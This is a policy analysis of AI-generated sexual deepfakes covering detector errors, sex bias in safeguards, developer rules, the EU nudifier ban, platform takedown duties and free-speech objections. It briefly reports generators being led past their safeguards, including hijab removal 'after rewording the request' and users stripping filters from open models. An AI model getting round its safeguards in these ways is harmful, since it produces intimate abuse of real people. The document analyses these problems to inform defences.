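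Even with a good detector, needless refusals are common because most requests are harmless. A human reviewer found that 42% of the conversations Fontana and colleagues' model had flagged as sexual deepfakes were false alarms. These 1,117 false alarms made up only about 2.3% of the non-abusive conversations. The researchers wanted a sensitive detector because a person would check its results. A generator that refused every flagged request without that check would turn away many legitimate users.

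Fontana and colleagues don't divide the false alarms by sex, so their data can't show whether the detector was more likely to wrongly flag images of women, but there are good reasons to test for this. Ding and colleagues report that the sexual image collections used to train early face-swapping models showed mostly women. A detector trained on similar collections could learn to treat a woman's bare shoulders as a sign of sexual content. The EU's definition of intimate parts also includes exposed female breasts but not male ones, so software that applies it has to treat a shirtless woman differently from a shirtless man.

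Such a bias would harm the people the safeguard is meant to protect. A generator might refuse to retouch a candidate's campaign photograph because she is wearing a sleeveless dress, while accepting one of her male opponent in a T-shirt. The bias could also obstruct clothing shops and breast cancer clinics. The EU explicitly allows for virtual try-on tools that expose no intimate parts, and for medical simulations with the patient's consent.

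People also disagree about which pictures are abusive. Agreement among Fontana's three annotators was 0.73 on whether the user had asked for a sexual deepfake and 0.74 on whether Grok had made one, compared with 0.91 among checkers on the targets' sex. Several people should therefore judge the difficult test pictures, including some who wear the religious dress in question.

### Whether the rules should mention sex

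Developers could apply one rule to everyone or make the rule stricter for pictures of women, since most abuse targets them.

The first argument for applying the same rule to women and men is that men are victims too, including the male councillors whom blackmailers targeted in South Korea. A stricter rule for women would also require software to decide the sex of everyone in a picture. The labels from Fontana's model nearly always matched those of human checkers, but it labelled all 1,822 targets feminine or masculine, even though "androgynous" and "unclear" were also options. Women would also have more harmless pictures refused than men, including pictures of themselves.

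The case for stricter safeguards on pictures of women is that the same request is more likely to be abusive than it would be for a picture of a man. Suppose a vague request to change someone's outfit is abusive 20% of the time when the picture shows a woman and 4% of the time when it shows a man. Refusing 1,000 such requests for pictures of women would prevent 200 abusive pictures and block 800 harmless ones, compared with 40 and 960 for pictures of men.

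The better approach is to base the rule on the type of edit and consider the person's sex only in testing. A strict rule against undressing people, making their clothes transparent or putting them in sexual poses will mostly protect women, because abusers mostly request those edits for women, but it will also protect men who are targeted. The developer can then adjust the checks until few abusive edits of people in any group succeed, and run more tests on the groups that abusers target most. The number of refusals will still differ between groups, since a generator that receives more abusive requests about women should refuse more requests about women.

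The EU has taken roughly this approach. Its ban covers any identifiable person, and its recitals describe the abuse as violence "in particular" against women.

### Satire of the powerful

Donald Trump was the target in 20 of the Grok conversations, and putting a president in a ridiculous costume is political mockery. People in power should expect ridicule, and a developer who blocked every unflattering picture of a politician would be protecting the people who least need it. A block list of politicians would therefore suppress a lot of satire and leave almost all other victims unprotected.

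However, an exception for sexualised pictures of powerful people would also expose powerful women. Women ministers and party leaders are already more likely than other women MPs to appear on deepfake sites. Anyone who made a realistic picture of a woman minister in her underwear could call it satire, and the generator cannot reliably detect the motive.

A developer could still set rules based on the picture itself, allowing caricatures, absurd scenes and unflattering costumes while refusing realistic sexualised edits of anyone, including presidents. This would block some genuine satire, perhaps including some of the Trump pictures. The EU's ban is narrower. It doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or a picture of a president in a bunny suit.

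A visible label also helps with satire, because a false political scene does most of its damage when people believe it. Labels do much less for sexual deepfakes. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) note that many nudifiers already mark their output as fake, and cite a study in which people considered pornographic deepfakes no less wrong when they were labeled.

### What developers' policies say about real people

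Most of the large companies have published rules that should prevent this abuse, but their generators don't always follow them:

| Company | Published rule or announcement | What users or testers could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No sexually explicit content and no changes to a person's likeness without consent | Make bikini edits of women (December 2025); remove a hijab, but not a dress (October 2026) |
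| Google | The same | Make bikini edits of women (December 2025); remove a hijab after rewording the request (October 2026) |
| X | Measures against putting real people in revealing clothing | Get sexual deepfakes in about 3% of image conversations (February and March 2026) |
| Hugging Face | No sexual images of people without their consent | Undress women with seven of the nine most popular image editors (July 2026) |

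The descriptions of OpenAI's and Google's rules come from a summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025), and the companies may have changed the wording since. As summarised, the rule on likenesses is broad enough to cover a bikini edit or the removal of a real woman's hijab. The Guardian's portraits showed invented women, so the hijab edits didn't necessarily break the rule.

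*Most Hugging Face Image Editors Can Create Deepfake Nudes, Report Finds* (Vaswani, 2026) describes a test by AI Forensics, which also set up decoy editors on Hugging Face. The testers gave each editor the same simple, undisguised request. Hugging Face mainly hosts tools built by others, so it would have to check each tool or put a filter in front of all of them.

A published rule is easier to enforce if it describes the forbidden edits. Users and testers can't tell whether "sexually explicit" covers images of people in underwear, and a rule about consent doesn't explain how the company would know whether the person pictured had agreed. A company could publish examples of the edits it forbids, the evidence of consent it accepts and its refusal rates for each group.

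### Tools that nobody wants to make safe

These safeguards depend on developers who want them, and the makers of nudifiers do not. Ding and Suresh point out that blocking keywords and testing a model with hostile prompts don't work against nudifiers, because the user usually uploads a photograph and types nothing. They count about 200 such programs. Some work only on women, because their makers trained them only on pictures of women. A test set balanced by sex would reveal that bias, but making the tool work equally well on men would only produce more victims.

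Developers also have little control over models that people run at home. Once someone has downloaded an open model, they can remove its filters, add a likeness model and make pictures that no company checks. Cui and colleagues found that open models with inadequate safeguards accounted for most of the fakes on the image board they studied. Users there fulfilled 22.6% of requests, so a person without the equipment or skill still had a fair chance of getting a fake.

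Developers can do more before they release an open model, such as removing sexual pictures from the training data, which makes it harder for the model to generate a naked body. They can find child abuse material by comparing the data with databases of known illegal images. Ding and Suresh explain that nonconsensual pictures of adults are harder to filter out, because nothing in a picture shows whether the person consented to it. Filtering can also fail, since a model may still produce sexual images by combining what it learned from other pictures, and users can retrain it on the material the developer removed.

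### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures, videos or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Companies may not put a system on the market if making such material is its purpose, as with a nudifier. They also may not do so if the system lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical changes. The second rule covers general image generators with weak filters.

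The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. A company's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The company will therefore need test results, and it must consider users who try to get around the filters. The regulation doesn't require separate results for women and men or for different skin tones, so a company could comply based on average results while protecting some groups badly.

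According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

The ban doesn't cover bikini edits and similar changes of clothing, so a generator could comply and still make most of the kinds of picture that users got from Grok. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, so the ban on using such systems probably doesn't apply to a man who makes fakes at home for himself, although criminal law may. It is unclear whether adding a likeness model to an open generator counts as a significant technical change. If it does, the generator's developer may not be responsible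 for what the combination produces.

Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to gateway pages and the misuse of open models. They also warn that bans may drive the tools underground. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harm is real but argues that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure, when the AI Act already provided for a regular review of prohibited systems. It adds that companies can still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

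The day after the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short for authorities to investigate a site, let alone fine its owner. A useful check in mid-2027 would cover new nudifiers as well as those ten, because the owner of a blocked site can reopen it under another name.

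## Deciding whom platforms protect first

Safeguards in image generators don't apply to nudifiers or models that people run at home. Once someone has made a fake, its victim depends on the companies that spread it or make it easy to find, such as social networks, search engines and web hosts. These companies can't examine everything at once, so they need to decide what to examine first.

### The case for each of three policies

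Platforms could protect candidates and officeholders first. Researchers found sexual fakes of eight of the roughly 279 women in the European Parliament on the sites they searched, probably a far higher rate than among women in general. The abuse may also harm voters. The European Parliamentary Research Service argues that attackers want to undermine women's credibility and deter them from public life.

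Timing adds to the case, because if a fake appears two days before a vote, a platform with 48 hours to remove it could leave it online until the polls close. Intimate images can also affect who runs. The 19th describes how Susanna Gibson narrowly lost a race for the Virginia legislature after a Republican operative gave The Washington Post recordings of sexually explicit livestreams of her and her husband. The recordings were real, but young women later told Gibson that fear of similar attacks had put them off running.

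The opposite policy puts private people and minors first, because there are many of them and they have little help. Nina Jankowicz, whose organisation, the American Sunlight Project, audited Congress, said in its announcement that the vast majority of targets are private citizens and even minors. Evidence from 4chan, an anonymous message board, supports her claim about private citizens. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read the text of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's "Adult Requests" board and found that 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. Most seemed to concern private individuals, often the poster's girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

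A private victim may know her abuser, or even sit next to him every day. She also can't respond as Giorgia Meloni did, by publishing a fake of herself with a warning. *Meloni's AI warning highlights Europe's fight against 'nudification' apps*, a Euronews story carried by Newswav, notes that public figures may have lawyers and platforms but most victims do not.

A third policy would give every report the same deadline and have platforms actively search for deepfakes of people in groups known to be at risk. Platforms would not have to decide who counts as a public figure, which is hard to judge in the case of a local councillor or an activist with 5,000 followers. Searching matters because the deadline starts only when somebody reports an image, and many victims don't know that an image of them exists.

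### Who gets help now

After the American Sunlight Project warned members of Congress that they appeared on deepfake sites, the material depicting most of them soon disappeared. The project called this a "large disparity of privilege", because women without the resources of a member of Congress would be unlikely to get such a quick response.

That is plausible, but the researchers could not explain the removals. In a passage of the study quoted by The 19th, they acknowledge that the timing may be coincidental, but they left this caution out of their press announcement. They could have tested for coincidence by recording what the same sites held on 26 women outside politics and checking again two days later. If little of that material had disappeared, the notice to Congress would be the likely cause.

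Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how X handles reports by making 50 realistic nudes of invented people and posting them there. They reported 25 under X's rule against non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringements. X removed every image reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In three weeks, it removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity and did not penalize the accounts that had posted them.

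All 25 reports failed, which is enough to rule out a good removal rate. If X had been removing one in nine such images, 25 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. The main weakness is that five accounts had posted all 25 images, so X may have treated them alike. The test also predates the American removal duty, although the paper appeared in conference proceedings only in October 2026, according to *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, a summary from UMSI at the University of Michigan.

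The two cases aren't directly comparable, because one concerns deepfake sites and the other a social network. The comparison within the X test is more informative, because the same company handled the same kind of picture at the same time. X acted within about a day when copyright law applied, so it evidently had the means to act on the other reports.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy rule, though. The photographer owns the copyright in a picture, so a woman may have a claim if someone altered her selfie but usually not if someone altered a portrait that another person took. To make a claim, she must also give her full name and address. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Law of One's Own* that the law, which Congress designed for copyright holders, works badly for victims of intimate-image abuse. Jankowicz told The 19th that she had pursued a copyright claim over deepfakes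 of herself and that the videos spread anyway.

### Comparing the groups

The three policies differ mainly in which of four considerations they favour:

| | Women in parliament | Private adults | Minors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk per person | About 2% to 3% had live images in the European audits | Unknown, probably much lower | Unknown |
| Number of victims | Dozens found across 28 parliaments | Most requests on the image boards studied | 6.7% of sexual requests to decoy tools on Hugging Face |
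| Severity | Harm to the woman, and possibly to an election or to who stands | Harm to the woman, often from someone in her daily life | Harm to a child, and illegal whatever anyone consented to |
| Access to help | Staff, lawyers and journalists | Usually only the platform's own form | Stricter laws and dedicated hotlines |

Risk per person helps platforms decide whom to search for, but it is a poor guide to whose report to handle first, because everyone who files a valid report is already a victim. Severity and urgency matter more for ordering reports.

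Priority also helps a small group more than a large one, and delays other people less. Suppose 9,600 reports are waiting, 48 of them from politicians, and reviewers handle 400 an hour. If the politicians go first, reviewers finish their reports in about seven minutes, and everyone else waits up to seven minutes longer than if reports were reviewed in random order. If everyone else goes first, they save less than four minutes on average, while the politicians wait almost 24 hours.

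Private victims need a place in the queue and someone to help them find copies, write reports and appeal refusals. This help makes more difference to people who have none. In the audit of Congress, material on 14 of the 26 members (54%) disappeared within 48 hours of the notice. Suppose politicians succeed at that rate, 10% of private victims succeed alone, and a support worker can raise either rate to 90%. Helping 100 politicians would then produce 36 more removals, compared with 80 for 100 private victims.

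A sensible order would therefore put minors first, then urgent cases, such as threats, fast-spreading posts or a fake of a candidate shortly before a vote. Any victim's case could qualify as urgent, and a minister with no upcoming election would get no special priority. Support staff should mostly help private victims. Searching by name suits politicians, but for private people, moderators could search for threads that request fakes and for links to nudifiers.

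### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms in the United States to offer a clear way to report intimate images, real or fake. They must remove a verified image and identical copies within 48 hours of the report. The news site Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found some reporting mechanism on all of them except Apple's App Store (*Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*).

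Some of the forms were hard to find or use. Bluesky placed the option under "Adult content" and required an account, which a private victim may not have. Indicator also cites a review by Cornell Tech student Rachel Keels, which found that adverts for paid removal services can push the free forms down the search results. A senator's staff would probably still find the right form, but a frightened teenager might pay for a service she doesn't need.

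The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, according to Newsroom America, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites victims to report any platform that misses the deadline. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a platform under the Act yet. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that she expects uneven enforcement, with little consequence for platforms close to the administration, particularly X. Repeating the 2024 test on X would show whether the duty has changed anything there.

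Britain passed a similar rule in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* says platforms "will be subject" to a 48-hour duty, but Shultz and colleagues, writing in October, treat the duty as already in force. A victim in Britain should check with Ofcom, the communications regulator, before relying on the deadline. Platforms that don't comply could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, according to UKTN's *New law requires tech firms to take down non-consensual images* (2026). Kingsley Napley (2026), another law firm, adds that executives could go to prison if they ignore an Ofcom order to remove an image.

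The EU has no fixed deadline. Shultz and colleagues explain that under its Digital Services Act (DSA), small sites only have to respond to reports, and only the largest platforms and search engines must assess risks. Most of the 200 sites they searched are small, and many have owners or servers outside the EU. Rochel reports that 119 members of the European Parliament are pressing for stricter measures.

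Even if platforms always met the deadline, removal would come late for some victims. Li and colleagues note that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so a platform could comply and still leave a fake up when it draws the most attention. X handled copyright reports in 25 hours, which shows that a shorter limit is practical, at least for a large company.

### Matching pictures and matching faces

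Platforms can block new copies of a known image by using a hash, a short code that software computes from the image, and rejecting any upload whose code is the same or nearly the same. StopNCII, a free service that several social networks use, lets adults submit hashes of their intimate images. UKTN reports that the British government wants victims to be able to report an image once and have it removed from several platforms, and removed again whenever someone uploads it.

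Hashing helps only people who have a copy of the picture, so it can't protect a woman who has never seen the fake. Li and colleagues also warn that small edits can get a copy past the filter. Nudifiers make the problem worse, because an abuser who runs the same photograph through the tool again gets a new picture with a different hash.

The method works better for images of children. All pictures of child sexual abuse are illegal, so a platform can block every match without asking who consented, whereas fakes of adults appear alongside pornography that adults made willingly. In November 2026, Ofcom announced rules requiring sites and apps to introduce more robust measures against child sexual abuse material (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). Two months earlier, Ofcom (2026) had warned companies that they had only weeks to put in place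 measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Likeness detection looks for a person's face instead of a particular picture, so it can find fakes the person doesn't know about. YouTube began offering it in October 2025 to creators in its Partner Program, whose channels earn advertising money. Once creators prove who they are, the software shows them videos that appear to contain their face. Meta began testing a related system in 2024 that compares faces in suspected scam adverts with the profile pictures of public figures. Both tools started with people who are already well known, and Meta's addresses fraud, where politicians are frequent targets.

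Extending such a search to everyone would be difficult. Suppose a platform receives 10 million pictures a day and the software wrongly matches one comparison in 100 million. With 1,000 politicians registered, the software would produce 100 false matches a day, which a small team could check. With 10 million people registered, it would produce a million. If the platform sent the matches straight to the registered people, each would receive a stranger's picture about every ten days, and some would be intimate. The platform would also hold face data on 10 million people and would need to stop stalkers from registering other people's faces.

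A smaller version seems reasonable for candidates during a campaign and for any victim who has already reported a fake. The second group would include private people without requiring everyone to register. Sites that exist to spread sexual deepfakes would never install the software, so their victims need other tools.

### Search results that outlast the site

De-indexing removes a page from search results, whether or not the page still exists. Shultz used the June 2026 seizure of a large deepfake site to test how quickly this happens. More than a month later, his searches for members of national parliaments still returned 47 Google records from that site. In late September, nearly four months after the seizure, Shultz and colleagues still found records from the site for ten members of the European Parliament. They also found results for ten members from sites that New York prosecutors had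 seized more recently.

These records no longer lead to a picture, but they link a woman's name to a deepfake site, and an employer or voter who sees one may assume the worst. An ordinary search for her name covers far more sites than the audits did, so the same record might appear far down the results.

Under the EU's data protection law, a victim has to ask for removal one web address at a time. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove all results for a site automatically once authorities have seized it. This rare measure would serve a minister and a schoolteacher equally, since neither would need to know about the results or file a report. It is also unlikely to delete lawful material, because a court or prosecutor has already acted against the site. Britain's new law also covers material that is still online. A UK government policy paper describes applying the removal duty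 to search services as well as social platforms. Under the paper, ministers can also set rules on what a report to a search engine must contain, so the details may still change.

### App stores, adverts and payments

Acting against the businesses that support nudifiers protects people before anyone makes a fake of them, including those who would never find out. In a blog post, Shultz writes that links advertising these apps on mainstream social platforms rose by more than 2,400% over two years. He and others found thousands of nudifier adverts on Facebook with invented or unverifiable names where EU law requires advertisers to state who benefits and who pays. Adverts aimed at Singapore and Taiwan gave details that looked genuine, mostly those of businesses in Southeast Asia. Meta could apparently collect real names where local rules pushed it to.

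Shultz proposes that platforms accept adverts only from verified businesses, and that app stores, hosts and advertising networks stop distributing and profiting from tools whose main use is abuse. His team's later report adds payment companies and domain registrars to that list. Tests of app stores in 2026 still found dozens of apps that could undress women in photos.

Such pressure can have immediate effects. MrDeepFakes closed after a service provider that its owners called critical withdrew permanently. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research showing that sites and creators often adapt, for example by taking cryptocurrency when card companies leave. Cutting off payments probably works best against paid apps that need casual customers, who are less likely to bother to buy cryptocurrency. It will do little to stop volunteers who make fakes for strangers on a message board.

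### Whether laws lower exposure

In Shultz's preliminary study of eight democracies, members of parliament were less exposed in countries with laws against sexual deepfakes. His full study of the EU's 27 countries did not find this, and he attributes that result to weak enforcement.

The difference could easily be chance. A law applies to a whole country, so the first study had only eight cases to compare, however many legislators it covered. Suppose four countries had laws and four did not, each parliament had 275 members, and the searches found 20 names in the countries with laws and 40 in those without. The second rate would be twice the first. If one country accounted for 20 of the 40, perhaps because a single prolific user disliked its politicians, leaving it out would reduce the ratio from 2 to 1.3.

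The choice of sites could also matter. The full study covered many more sites, and the best-known ones may be more willing to delete material under legal threat, while obscure ones may ignore the law. If so, a longer list would dilute a real effect. Laws also vary between countries. Italy's offence dates only from October 2025, nine months before the searches for the full study, and police act on it only if the victim complains.

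Two further problems could hide an effect of the laws in the full study. It counted dead search results as exposure, so a law that led a site to delete a fake might not have lowered the count. Countries with more deepfake abuse may also be more likely to pass laws. If a law cut the rate among women MPs in one country from 12% to 8%, while the rate in a country without a law stayed at 6%, a single search after the law would still find a higher rate in the country with the law.

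Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked at the abusers instead. They tracked 4chan and two unnamed pornographic websites from November 2024 to September 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepFakes closed a week later. For each section of a site devoted to fakes or AI images, the researchers built a comparison from a weighted mix of the same site's other sections, choosing weights that matched its activity before the vote. They then measured how far the section departed from the mix afterwards. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the exercise for every other section, as if it had been the affected one, and ranked the results:

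| Section | Change in posts per week, relative to the comparison | Rank of the departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The first three rises are larger than chance would normally produce, although the evidence for 4chan is weaker because it comes from only ten sections. The last two changes could be due to chance.

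This is good evidence that the vote did not scare users off these sites, but weaker evidence for Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's conclusion that the vote and the closure caused the rise. AI image tools improved quickly during 2025, which would have increased posts in the AI sections but not in the others. The "AI-generated" tag on Website B presumably also covers pictures of invented people. The rise on Website A began in March, before the House voted.

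Some of the increase came from users who left MrDeepFakes, but probably not all of it. That site received about 48,700 posts between its launch in early 2018 and late 2023, or roughly 160 a week. Website A alone gained more than four times that number.

The data also end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove reported images within 48 hours, so the study tests the threat of prosecution and can't show whether the removal duty works. At least some users keep close track of the law. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make these fakes, quotes a 4chan user who compared the American and British rules in August 2025 and decided that "UK bros are safe for now" when making fakes of celebrities. The user may have misread British law, but rules that differ between countries encourage that kind of calculation. *It Takes a Forum* also argues that platforms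 need to act together. According to Shultz, 4chan's requests board closed in May 2026 after its daily activity had nearly tripled in a year.

In a better test, researchers would repeat the same search of the same sites every six months. They would count only images that were still online and had appeared since the previous search, and compare countries that had just passed a law with countries that had not. That would separate a law's effect from the problem that prompted it.

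### The free-speech objection

Pfefferkorn's main criticism of the American removal duty is that it rewards platforms for deleting too much. Platforms have 48 hours to decide, face large fines if they leave up an image they should have removed, and have immunity if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Suppose the fine is $50,000 and a reviewer thinks a report has a 2% chance of being valid. Leaving the image up has an expected cost of $1,000 and removing it costs nothing, so the company will remove it, even though 98 of every 100 such reports are invalid.

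Pfefferkorn expects people to exploit the Take It Down Act against transgender people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech. Donald Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". The law covers only intimate images, so it gives him no right to have ordinary mockery removed, but a cautious platform might remove some anyway.

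Critics make a related argument about bans on the tools. In July 2026 Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, condemned nudification apps but called Minnesota's ban on the technology badly overbroad and probably unconstitutional. Grok's developer, xAI, has sued to block the ban.

One reply is that the abuse also suppresses speech. The 19th cites research in which 41% of women aged 18 to 29 censored themselves to avoid online harassment. That figure covers harassment of every kind. It shows that leaving everything online also limits free expression, though not that faster removal would make women speak more freely.

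A stronger reply is that a sexual deepfake is usually easy to distinguish from political argument. People can criticise a minister's policies without making a realistic fake nude of her, and a cartoon or an obvious joke falls outside the American definition. The law also covers real pictures, and most of the hard cases involve those. A journalist may have good reason to publish evidence of a politician's misconduct, and a sex worker's former partner may report pictures that she chose to post.

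Platforms could handle these cases by hiding a reported picture at once, telling the person who posted it, and restoring it if the report is false. Wrongly hiding a picture for three days does less damage, in most cases, than leaving a fake nude visible for that long. Copyright law already lets uploaders contest a removal and allows penalties for knowingly false claims, and legislators could add both provisions to the rules on intimate images.

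The objection is strongest against a faster removal process for politicians, since they have more to gain than most people from getting embarrassing pictures removed. A platform that offers one should limit it to intimate images and publish how many requests officeholders made, how many it granted and how many pictures it later restored.
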